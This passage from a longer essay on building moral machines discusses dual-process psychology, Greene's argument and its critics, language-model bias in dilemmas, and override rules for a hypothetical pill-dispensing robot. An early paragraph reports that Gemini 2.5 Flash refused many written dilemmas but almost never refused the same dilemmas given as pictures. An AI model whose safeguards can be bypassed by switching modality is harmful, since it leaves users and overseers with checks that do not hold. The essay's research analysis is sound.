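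The researchers tested six AI models that can process pictures. The models received each dilemma as plain text, as their own written description of a picture, or as the picture itself with the dilemma's text printed on it. One experiment varied the ratio of lives saved to lives lost from 1:10 to 10:1. With plain text, the chance that Llama 3.2 90B would act rose from about 10 per cent at the worst ratio to 60 per cent at the best. With pictures, it stayed between 30 and 35 per cent at every ratio. LLaVA, an older model, was cautious with text but chose to act almost every time with pictures.

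The paper explains this by likening the pictures to fast intuition, which overrides slower, safer reasoning. But under the pairing claim, intuition favours deontological answers, and the pictures made several models' answers less deontological. When someone's death was the means of saving the others, the odds that Llama would act fell by about a third with plain text but rose by about 6 per cent with pictures. The pictures made Llama less sensitive to the numbers and less reluctant to use people, whereas Greene's theory would predict more reluctance.

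The researchers also offer an explanation that doesn't rely on psychology, which is that developers do most of their safety training on text. This fits their observation that Gemini 2.5 Flash often refused to answer the written dilemmas but almost never refused when given pictures, and it suggests safety training with pictures as a remedy. The main result, that the same dilemma can get a different verdict when presented as a picture, matters whichever explanation is right, because if the pill robot sees through a camera, its designer can't rely on written test cases.

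MoralityGym, the set of trolley-style problems, is more closely connected to the theory, because one of its rankings of norms is called DualProcess. That ranking puts avoiding personal harm to humans above minimizing the number of humans harmed, and then does the same for animals and robots. Rosen and colleagues defend it with Greene's psychology, but also with the view of many philosophers that both the consequences and the nature of an act matter.

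They trained agents by trial and error and scored how well each one followed the ranking. In the problem where the agent can push one person, hit a switch or do nothing, an agent that lost reward for breaking the norms scored 0.93 out of 1. An agent rewarded only for reaching its goal scored 0.41, slightly worse than one that moved at random (0.47). The penalized agent also scored highest on all the other problems. Penalties therefore helped a great deal, while ordinary training did not produce moral behaviour by itself.

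The scores and the philosophical defence of the ranking would both hold even if the dual-process psychology were false. The ranking also only lists what matters most, and doesn't distinguish fast processes from slow ones.

Rosen and colleagues say they want agents that reason about morality in a way consistent with human cognition, but they compare the agents with a ranking rather than with people. A high score is poor evidence of human-like reasoning. In one problem where the agent can also sacrifice itself, an agent that moved at random scored 0.96, while one trained with explicit safety constraints scored 0.85. This is probably because an agent moving at random rarely pushes anyone, and not pushing anyone comes first in the ranking.

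### Where language models differ from people

Direct comparisons with people are more informative. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder found that language models preferred doing nothing in moral dilemmas more strongly than people did. Unlike people, most of the models were also biased towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse a model's advice.

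A model could look deontological because it favors inaction, as people can, or because it favors answering "no". A designer can check for the first bias with the CNI model's dilemmas, some of which have a norm that requires action. To check for the second, the designer can reword the questions so that "yes" means leaving things alone.

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, looked at how verdicts change with the details of a case. They started with 302 dilemmas in which someone could break a moral rule, and wrote up to three variations of each. One variation spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, one described the victims' suffering vividly, and one replaced a stranger with someone close, such as a family member. They gave these to 22 language models, and 20 of the dilemmas to 132 people.

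Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. The benefits had the largest effect on most models. People responded most strongly to the relationship, which moved them by about 12 points, compared with 10 or 11 for the suffering and 8 for the benefits. Sauter and Schirmer suggest a System 1 and System 2 interpretation, but the difference between models and people doesn't depend on it.

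The models that agreed with people on the original dilemmas were not always the ones that changed their minds in the same places. The researchers sorted answers into three groups (break the rule, keep it, or ambiguous) and correlated the shifts in people's and models' answers across the dilemmas:

| | GPT-4o mini | OpenHermes 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the original dilemmas | 65% | 35% |
| Correlation of shifts: benefits | 0.40 | 0.52 |
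| Correlation of shifts: suffering | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Correlation of shifts: relationship | 0.28 | 0.18 |

OpenHermes agreed with people on only 7 of the 20 original dilemmas, but its shifts resembled theirs more closely than GPT-4o mini's did for two of the three variations. Twenty dilemmas are too few to rank the models with confidence, since a correlation of 0.52 in a sample that small has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.8. Both models are also old. But the method is good for any designer who claims that a machine gives human answers. If the pill robot agrees with people about telling a daughter, the designer should also check what happens when the daughter is replaced by a neighbour, or when the old man is frightened.

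### Should a machine copy people at all?

The best reason to copy human judgment is that moral rules have exceptions nobody thought to write down, and people often handle them sensibly. Awad and colleagues point out that top-down and bottom-up designs can both miss such exceptions. A machine that worked the way people do might extend its judgments to new cases as they would.

In *On How to Build a Moral Machine* (2013), Paul Bello and Selmer Bringsjord argued that work on moral machines should pay attention to human psychology. A machine that makes moral judgments needs concepts such as a person, free will and responsibility, and philosophers have not agreed on what these are. They proposed studying the concepts that ordinary people use, and how these depend on the way the human mind works. They hoped that a machine with similar concepts could explain itself in terms people understand. For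 example, "I didn't know he was allergic" makes sense as an excuse only to someone who thinks that ignorance can reduce blame.

This argument doesn't depend on the dual-process theory. The designer needs to know how people think about blame and intention, and could learn this from studies unrelated to fast and slow thinking.

In *Computational ethics*, Awad, Levine and colleagues propose a larger programme modelled on Marr's work on vision, which helped both psychologists and engineers by describing seeing as an algorithm. They want to state theories of morality just as precisely, because engineers can't program most current theories, which predict only that people will choose one option more often in some circumstances than in others.

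The comparison with vision is encouraging but imperfect. If a machine mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit, everyone can agree that it is wrong, and engineers can correct it whether or not people make the same mistake. In ethics, people's judgments are often the only standard available, and some of them are bad, so a machine that copied them faithfully would copy their faults too. The computational ethics programme acknowledges that people overlook relevant factors, get confused when values conflict, and let fear or dislike of particular groups affect their decisions.

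For this reason, the programme adopts reflective equilibrium rather than copying whatever people say. In this method from philosophy, you adjust both your principles and your judgments about cases until they agree. For example, many people might think that an algorithm for allocating donated kidneys should favour patients in better general health. Researchers could then find that this principle disadvantages poor patients, who tend to have more illnesses besides kidney disease, and revise it.

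Removing a human prejudice is sensible and improves the machine, but it also makes the machine less like a person, which weakens the claim that it judges as people do. The designer then needs a moral reason for each correction and for each human habit left in place.

How much of human judgment a machine should copy depends on what the machine is for. If the pill robot has to predict how the daughter will react to the news, it should reproduce her mistakes, because a forecast that leaves them out will be wrong. Those mistakes are not worth reproducing when it decides whether to tell her. One robot could do both jobs, with a model of how people judge and a separate standard for what to do.

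### Will people understand and trust it?

Trust depends on what people believe about a machine, and they mostly can't see how it works, so someone could trust a machine that thinks nothing like a person or distrust one that thinks exactly like a person. Awad and colleagues argue in *Computational ethics* that black-box methods undermine trust, and that people will trust AI more if it is developed responsibly and transparently and they know it is sensitive to their rights. This is plausible, but they argue for it without testing it in an experiment. It is also a reason to be open about how the machine works, rather than to make it work like a person.

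Experiments show that people's trust in someone can depend on the kind of moral decision that person makes. In *The costs of being consequentialist*, participants read about people who faced moral dilemmas. They strongly preferred the person who rejected the consequentialist option when it meant sacrificing someone, but not when it meant treating strangers and family alike. But in the early studies' sacrificial dilemmas, the person who refused acknowledged the other side and the consequentialist never did, so participants might have disliked the consequentialist's lack of doubt rather than the decision. The researchers therefore removed these acknowledgments from their fourth study.

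These were judgments about human beings, and people may want something different from machines. In 2015, Bertram Malle and colleagues asked people about a trolley-style dilemma in which either a person or a robot had to decide. Participants expected the robot, more than the person, to sacrifice one life to save several, and blamed it more if it didn't. A robot that perfectly copied human reluctance to make that sacrifice could therefore get more blame than a person for the same decision.

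A designer can test whether human-like processing increases users' trust by building two versions of the pill robot that give the same verdicts, one with separate fast and slow parts and one without. Half the users of each version hear that it "thinks about right and wrong the way you do", and the other half hear a neutral description. If the description raises trust and the design makes no difference, users are responding to the claim rather than to the processing.

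More trust isn't always better, either. Suppose the robot gives good advice in 80 cases out of 100. Users given the neutral description follow 70 of the 80 good recommendations and 12 of the 20 bad ones. Users given the flattering description trust the robot more, and follow 78 of the good ones and 19 of the bad ones. If the 7 extra bad recommendations do more harm than the 8 extra good ones do good, the added trust leaves users worse off.

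Users' understanding of the robot needs a separate test, because people can trust a robot they don't understand. The designer could show users some of the robot's past verdicts and ask them to predict the next 50. If they predict well, they understand the robot well enough to notice when it is likely to go wrong. They might predict even more accurately with a robot that follows three short rules, though nobody would say it judges as people do.

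## Testing a rule that lets slow reasoning overrule intuition

Suppose the pill robot should keep the old man's secret according to its learned model, but should phone his daughter according to its explicit reasoning. Many hybrid designs settle such conflicts with an override rule that makes the system follow the reasoning. The rule affects the outcome only when the two parts disagree, so a designer has to defend it on those cases.

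A designer who bases that defence on the dual-process theory needs the reliability claim, that deliberation deserves more trust than intuition, at least on unfamiliar problems. Greene argued for this claim at length in the 2014 article.

### Greene's argument, step by step

Dale and Gawronski (2022), in *Brains, trains, and ethical claims*, set out Greene's reasoning as numbered premises. This version is adapted from theirs, and marks which premises are empirical and which are moral:

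1. People's answers to trolley cases depend strongly on personal force, which roughly means pushing the victim with one's own muscles. (Empirical)
2. Whether someone uses personal force makes no difference to whether the sacrifice is right. (Moral)
3. So people's answers to trolley cases are at least somewhat unreliable.
4. Automatic responses work well only on problems for which trial and error has prepared them. (Empirical)
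5. Many important moral problems, such as climate change and global poverty, are unfamiliar in this sense. (Empirical)
6. Conscious reasoning works better than automatic responses on unfamiliar problems. (Empirical, once people agree on what counts as "better")
7. So people should rely less on automatic responses to these problems and more on conscious reasoning.

A designer who only wants an override rule can stop there, without the pairing claim that Greene needs to reach consequentialism.

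### Does pushing matter to people?

Greene (2010), in *Notes on “The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience” by Selim Berker*, a work in progress, describes an experiment with four versions of the footbridge case. Participants' approval depended on whether the agent pushed the stranger, and hardly at all on touch or distance. When the agent pushed the stranger by hand, 31 per cent approved, and when the agent used a pole, 33 per cent did. When the agent instead hit a switch that dropped the stranger through a trapdoor, 59 per cent approved if the switch was next to the stranger and 63 per cent if it was somewhere else.

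Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, repeated this work in 45 countries. Theirs was a registered report, which means that the journal reviewed the plan before they collected the data. They recruited 27,502 people but excluded 80.6 per cent of them from the main analysis, most often because they already knew about trolley problems. Participants rated how acceptable the sacrifice was on a scale from 1 to 9, in a trolley dilemma and in a similar one about a speedboat and people drowning. Personal force lowered the ratings in all three groups of countries:

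| Countries | Drop in trolley dilemma (points) | Drop in speedboat dilemma (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern | 0.85 | 1.18 |
| Southern | 1.10 | 0.72 |
| Western | 0.59 | 0.51 |

In each of these six comparisons, the data were at least 25 times as likely if personal force had an effect as if it had none. The conclusion was the same when people who knew about trolley problems were kept in the analysis. The empirical premise about personal force is therefore well supported, unlike much of the research on sacrificial dilemmas.

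Bago and colleagues also tested whether personal force matters more when the victim's death is the means of saving the others than when it is a side effect. In the trolley dilemma, they found strong evidence for this in Western countries. The evidence fell just short of their threshold in Southern countries and was inconclusive in Eastern countries. When they included participants who knew about trolley problems, the evidence became strong in Southern countries too but stayed inconclusive in Eastern ones.

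This second result complicates the moral premise. Sackris and Dale (2024) point out in *Some Socratic Modesty* that participants in Greene's own research were willing to use personal force when the death was a side effect, as when someone rushing to a switch knocks a bystander off the bridge. People may therefore be objecting to something closer to forcibly using a person as a tool. Hardly anyone thinks pushing matters in itself, but many philosophers think using a person this way matters a great deal.

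Greene fairly replies that the stranger is a means to an end in all four versions of the footbridge case, so this can't explain why people judge using a pole to be so much worse than using a trapdoor. Some of people's answers do seem to be wrong, but the experiment doesn't show which.

### Berker's objection and Greene's reply

Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, criticized an earlier version of the argument, which claimed that emotional processes produce deontological intuitions by responding to morally irrelevant features. Berker noticed that the argument would be just as plausible without the word "emotional", or if people had a single moral faculty that responded to two kinds of feature. This is effectively the removal test, and removing the dual-process theory makes no difference to the argument. According to Berker, the argument depends on a judgment about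 which features matter morally, and brain scans can't provide that judgment.

Once the dispute is about which features matter, deontologists can argue that conscious cost-benefit reasoning leaves out something important, such as the fact that the five and the one are separate people, each with their own life to lose.

Berker also rejects an inference that an engineer might make, that intuitions are unreliable because they are heuristics, or rules of thumb. Psychologists can usually show that a heuristic misleads people by comparing its results with a known right answer, but in ethics people disagree about the right answer. Some heuristics are also perfectly reliable. For example, a number is divisible by three exactly when the sum of its digits is.

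In the notes, Greene replies with an example about juries. Research indicates that a defendant's race affects juries' decisions in death-penalty cases. Concluding that the juries are unfair also requires the moral premise that race should be irrelevant, but it would be absurd to say that the research contributes nothing. Similarly, the finding about personal force contributes something even though Greene needs a moral premise to use it.

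Greene is right about this, but the reply defends the finding about personal force, which concerns what people respond to, not how many processes they use. He brings the dual-process theory back in to identify which process is responsible. Someone who consciously counts lives will treat two cases alike if the same number of lives are at stake, so intuition, rather than counting, must be at fault when people treat the pole and the trapdoor differently.

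That shows only that counting avoids one mistake. A judge who decided every case by tossing a coin would never be influenced by the defendant's race either, but would still decide many cases wrongly.

Greene's best reply is the more general argument about unfamiliar problems, because it doesn't depend on anyone's view about pushing. He thinks it would be surprising if gut reactions handled such problems well, whatever standard people use to judge that. If he is right, Berker's objection doesn't apply to this half of the argument.

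### Unreliable compared with what?

Dale and Gawronski point out at the end of their paper that even if intuition does badly on unfamiliar problems, deliberation might do worse. Even if deliberation is reliable, it may not be more reliable than intuition.

Most of their paper is about the pairing claim, which they test with the CNI model. The model separately measures sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to norms, and preference for inaction. If emotional reactions to harm produce deontological judgments, making a dilemma feel more personal should make people more sensitive to norms. In two studies, it made them less sensitive to norms and more inclined to do nothing. In another study, putting people in a happy mood, which is supposed to dampen emotional reactions to harm, lowered their sensitivity to norms and left their preference for inaction unchanged. A defender of the pairing claim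 could explain the results for personal dilemmas by treating inaction as the deontological response that emotion produces, but would have to link emotion to norms instead to explain the mood result.

The researchers made a dilemma more personal by asking "would you do it?" instead of "is it acceptable?", and Dale and Gawronski concede that these questions differ in other ways. The result is further evidence against the pairing claim, but a designer whose slow part isn't supposed to be utilitarian can ignore it.

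Sackris and Dale's objections are harder to ignore because they apply even if the dual-process theory is true. They argue that the theory gives no clear ground for preferring one system to the other. One of their objections is that nobody knows which system produced which answer. Comparing five lives with one is so easy that people may approve of hitting the switch by intuition. Ezio Di Nucci gave participants a version in which they could also divert the trolley onto themselves, and then gave them the ordinary switch case. More than 60 per cent now refused to divert the trolley onto the one person. This result is a problem for Greene's argument on either of two explanations. Reflection may have changed their minds, in which case deliberation favoured the deontological answer, or the usual answer, that diverting the trolley is acceptable, may have been intuitive all along.

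This particular problem is much smaller for a machine, because an engineer can read the logs to see which part gave which verdict.

Another objection is that it's unclear what counts as unfamiliar. Dale (2020), in *Neurons and normativity*, had already criticized Greene's use of the idea, and Sackris and Dale take up the criticism. Any moral problem has some features people know well and others they don't. Trolley cases are bizarre, but people have plenty of experience comparing small numbers and making hard choices. People can't tell when to switch to deliberation unless they know which features make a problem unfamiliar.

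Sackris and Dale also dispute that deliberation does better on new problems. They describe a competition between computer programs that predicted, for example, dropout rates in Chicago's public schools. Some programs weighed all the available information and others used only one or two facts. The complicated programs did as well as the simple ones or slightly better on the data they had learned from, but the simple ones did better on new data. The complicated programs had picked up chance patterns in the original data, a mistake called overfitting. People who reason consciously also try to weigh many factors, so they might go wrong in the same way.

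The analogy is suggestive, but the new data concerned the same question as the old, and a different set of schools isn't an unfamiliar problem in Greene's sense. The example does show that considering more factors doesn't guarantee a better answer. Sackris and Dale don't claim much more than that, and they say they are not arguing that intuition is generally more reliable.

A designer can borrow part of Greene's argument for a machine, since learned models often do badly on cases unlike their training data. But if the slow part is a language model, it also learned from data, and a case that is new to the fast part may be just as new to it. The designer would have to test both on unfamiliar cases.

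### Other reasons to have two layers

In *Moral Thinking* (1981), the philosopher R. M. Hare defended a two-level structure on utilitarian grounds. At the intuitive level, people follow simple principles such as "keep your promises" without calculating. At the critical level, they use utilitarian reasoning to decide which principles it would be best for people to have, and to resolve conflicts between them. A being with unlimited knowledge and no bias could reason critically all the time, but ordinary people can't, because they have too little time and information and easily persuade themselves that the rules don't apply to them.

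Hare's theory is often a reason not to let slow reasoning overrule intuition on the spot. If the old man gives the robot an ingenious argument for hiding his symptoms from the doctor, the robot may reason it through and find no flaw. A robot built on Hare's model would usually stick to its principle anyway, and its designers would review the principle later, when nobody was trying to persuade the robot. Greene cites with approval Hare's view that in everyday life it is valuable not to stop and think about whether to keep a promise.

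This justification holds even if the dual-process theory is false, although it depends on some facts about people's limited time, information and self-control. The designer would replace these with facts about the machine, such as how easily users can manipulate its reasoning. The justification also depends on utilitarianism, so the designer has to defend utilitarianism instead of the dual-process theory.

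Computer science supplies another reason for having a fast layer. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, asks how much computation moral theories demand, and introduces the problem with a salad bar. Because ingredients that taste good separately can taste awful together, finding the best salad means considering every combination. With *n* ingredients there are

2ⁿ − 1

possible salads, which is 1,073,741,823 for 30 ingredients. Someone who could imagine one salad a second would need about 34 years. Actions combine in the same way, since phoning the daughter may be a good idea unless the robot has already phoned the doctor. Computers are faster than diners, but each extra option doubles the work. Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible and that mixing rules with reasoning about outcomes has benefits.

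That is a good argument for using quick rules, but it doesn't support letting the slow part make the final decision. If the slow part runs out of time, it may have examined only a small fraction of the possibilities.

The most practical reason for an override rule is that people can inspect explicit reasoning. *Minimum Levels of Interpretability for Artificial Moral Agents* (2023) treats the need to understand such machines as a matter of human safety. Suppose the fast and slow parts each get 80 cases out of 100 right. If a nurse reads the slow part's reasons and catches 5 of its 20 mistakes before they do any harm, following the slow part leaves 15 mistakes instead of 20. That is a reason to let the slow part overrule the fast one, even though its own verdicts are no more accurate. But this works only if somebody reads the reasons in time and the stated reasons are the ones that led to the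 verdict.

### A machine whose intuitions come from deliberation

Yaacov's *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* is a useful case because its slow part both overrules the fast part and trains it. The framework is a blueprint and not yet a working system. Its slow part is a language model that draws up a "moral map" of who is affected and what is at stake, then looks for a solution that satisfies everyone. For example, if one patient wants a breeze and another feels the cold, a robot nurse might put a quiet fan beside the first instead of opening a window. If the model can't find such a solution, it tries compromise or compensation, and only then weighs the remaining reasons against one another. A "moral threshold" rules out some arguments and outcomes from the start.

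Yaacov says that pairing this slow model with a fast one for urgent decisions mirrors dual-process models in psychology. To see what depends on that remark, delete each of the framework's premises in turn:

| Premise | Kind | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Several moral theories each capture something that matters | Moral | The slow part could apply a single theory, but there could still be two layers |
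| Anyone who faces a real dilemma and has time should look for considerations they have missed | Moral | The slow part loses its main claim to authority |
| Structured discussion brings such considerations to light | Empirical, about people | The designer has to show that the slow model's deliberation does this, which was necessary anyway |
| Some decisions can't wait | Practical | The machine doesn't need a fast part |
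| A fast model can learn to approximate the slow one's decisions | Engineering | Nobody can assume that quick decisions reflect the deliberation |
| The slow model can reconstruct the reasons for a quick decision | Engineering | Quick decisions have no explanation |
| People combine fast intuition with slow deliberation | Psychological | Only the likeness to people goes |

The framework passes easily. Its psychological premise is the only one that a designer could delete without replacing it or changing the machine.

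The premise about reconstructing reasons is more worrying. The fast model can't produce an explanation of its decision, so the slow model generates one afterwards. That explanation gives the reasons the slow model would have used, but the fast model's decision may have depended on something else, such as the mere presence of the word "daughter". Yaacov acknowledges that it is an open question whether the slow model's reasoning can reliably shape behaviour.

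Yaacov reverses the usual order by having deliberation come first and produce the intuitions. That makes the override rule easy to defend. The fast model is meant to reproduce the slow model's decisions, so if the two disagree about the same facts, the fast model has failed to do so.

A fast model trained to copy the slow one is a poor check on it. Suppose the slow model gets 10 yes-or-no cases out of 100 wrong, and the fast model copies it 95 per cent of the time. If the copying errors fall at random, the fast model will disagree with only about one in 20 of the slow model's mistakes. A fast model trained separately on people's verdicts might be much less accurate, getting 20 cases in 100 wrong, but if its mistakes were unrelated to the slow model's, it would disagree with 8 of the 10. It would also raise 18 false alarms among the other 90 cases, so a person would have to review 26 cases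 to catch 8 mistakes. That may be worthwhile for decisions about medical care, even if the fast model's verdict never overrules the slow one's.

Human intuitions do enter Yaacov's framework in another way. To set the moral threshold, the slow model learns from cases in which a respectable theory leads to an indefensible conclusion. In one case, act utilitarianism might justify a surgeon killing a patient for his organs. Yaacov rejects this partly because it contradicts widely held moral intuitions. So people's intuitions have already helped overrule one of the slow model's theories before that model teaches the fast one.

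### What an engineer has to argue for

Psychological findings don't settle whether slow reasoning should overrule intuition. Greene infers from people's aversion to personal force that they should sometimes disregard that aversion. Rosen and colleagues, who designed MoralityGym, cite similar findings to justify putting the avoidance of personal harm first. In another ranking, they give artificial agents a separate place because people hesitate to hurt a machine that seems to have intentions, even when they know it can't feel anything. Greene might well consider the appearance of intentions morally irrelevant. The two sides disagree about how much weight such reactions deserve, and the engineer has to take and defend a position on that.

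The engineer also needs evidence about the disagreements themselves. Suppose the pill robot's two parts disagree on 200 yes-or-no cases out of 1,000, and an ethics panel decides which part was right:

| Question | Fast part right | Slow part right |
|---|---|---|
| Should the robot share private information? | 56 | 24 |
| Is a health risk serious enough to act on? | 34 | 86 |
| Total | 90 | 110 |

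Following the fast part in privacy cases and the slow part in health cases would get 142 of the 200 cases right. Always following the slow part would get only 110 right, even though it is right more often overall than the fast part. The engineer should therefore justify an override rule separately for each kind of case, and check it on new cases in case the pattern was due to chance.

Some mistakes are also worse than others. Let *p* be the chance that the slow part is right when the two disagree. Let *F* be the harm from following the fast part when it is wrong, and *S* the harm from following the slow part when it is wrong. Letting the slow part win reduces the expected harm only if

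*p* × *F* > (1 − *p*) × *S*.

Suppose the slow part selects phoning the daughter about a health risk, and the fast part selects staying silent. If phoning her wrongly would be three times as bad as wrongly staying silent, the robot should phone only if *p* is above 75 per cent. In the table, the slow part is right about health in 86 cases out of 120, or 72 per cent. If that figure holds for this kind of disagreement, the robot should stay silent, even though the slow part is probably right. No experiment can establish that one mistake is three times as bad as the other, so the engineer has to give a moral argument for that number, preferably one that the old man and his daughter would both accept.

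The panel's verdicts need checking too. Sackris and Dale report a study by Paul Rehren and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong in which people judged the same sacrificial dilemmas twice, a week apart. About one in seven gave a different answer the second time, and few of those who changed their minds said they had thought about the dilemmas in between. A panel of experts who discuss each case may be more consistent. But if its verdicts also shift from week to week, a lead of 110 to 90 could disappear at the next meeting, so the engineer should ask the panel to judge the disputed cases again before building its answers into a rule.
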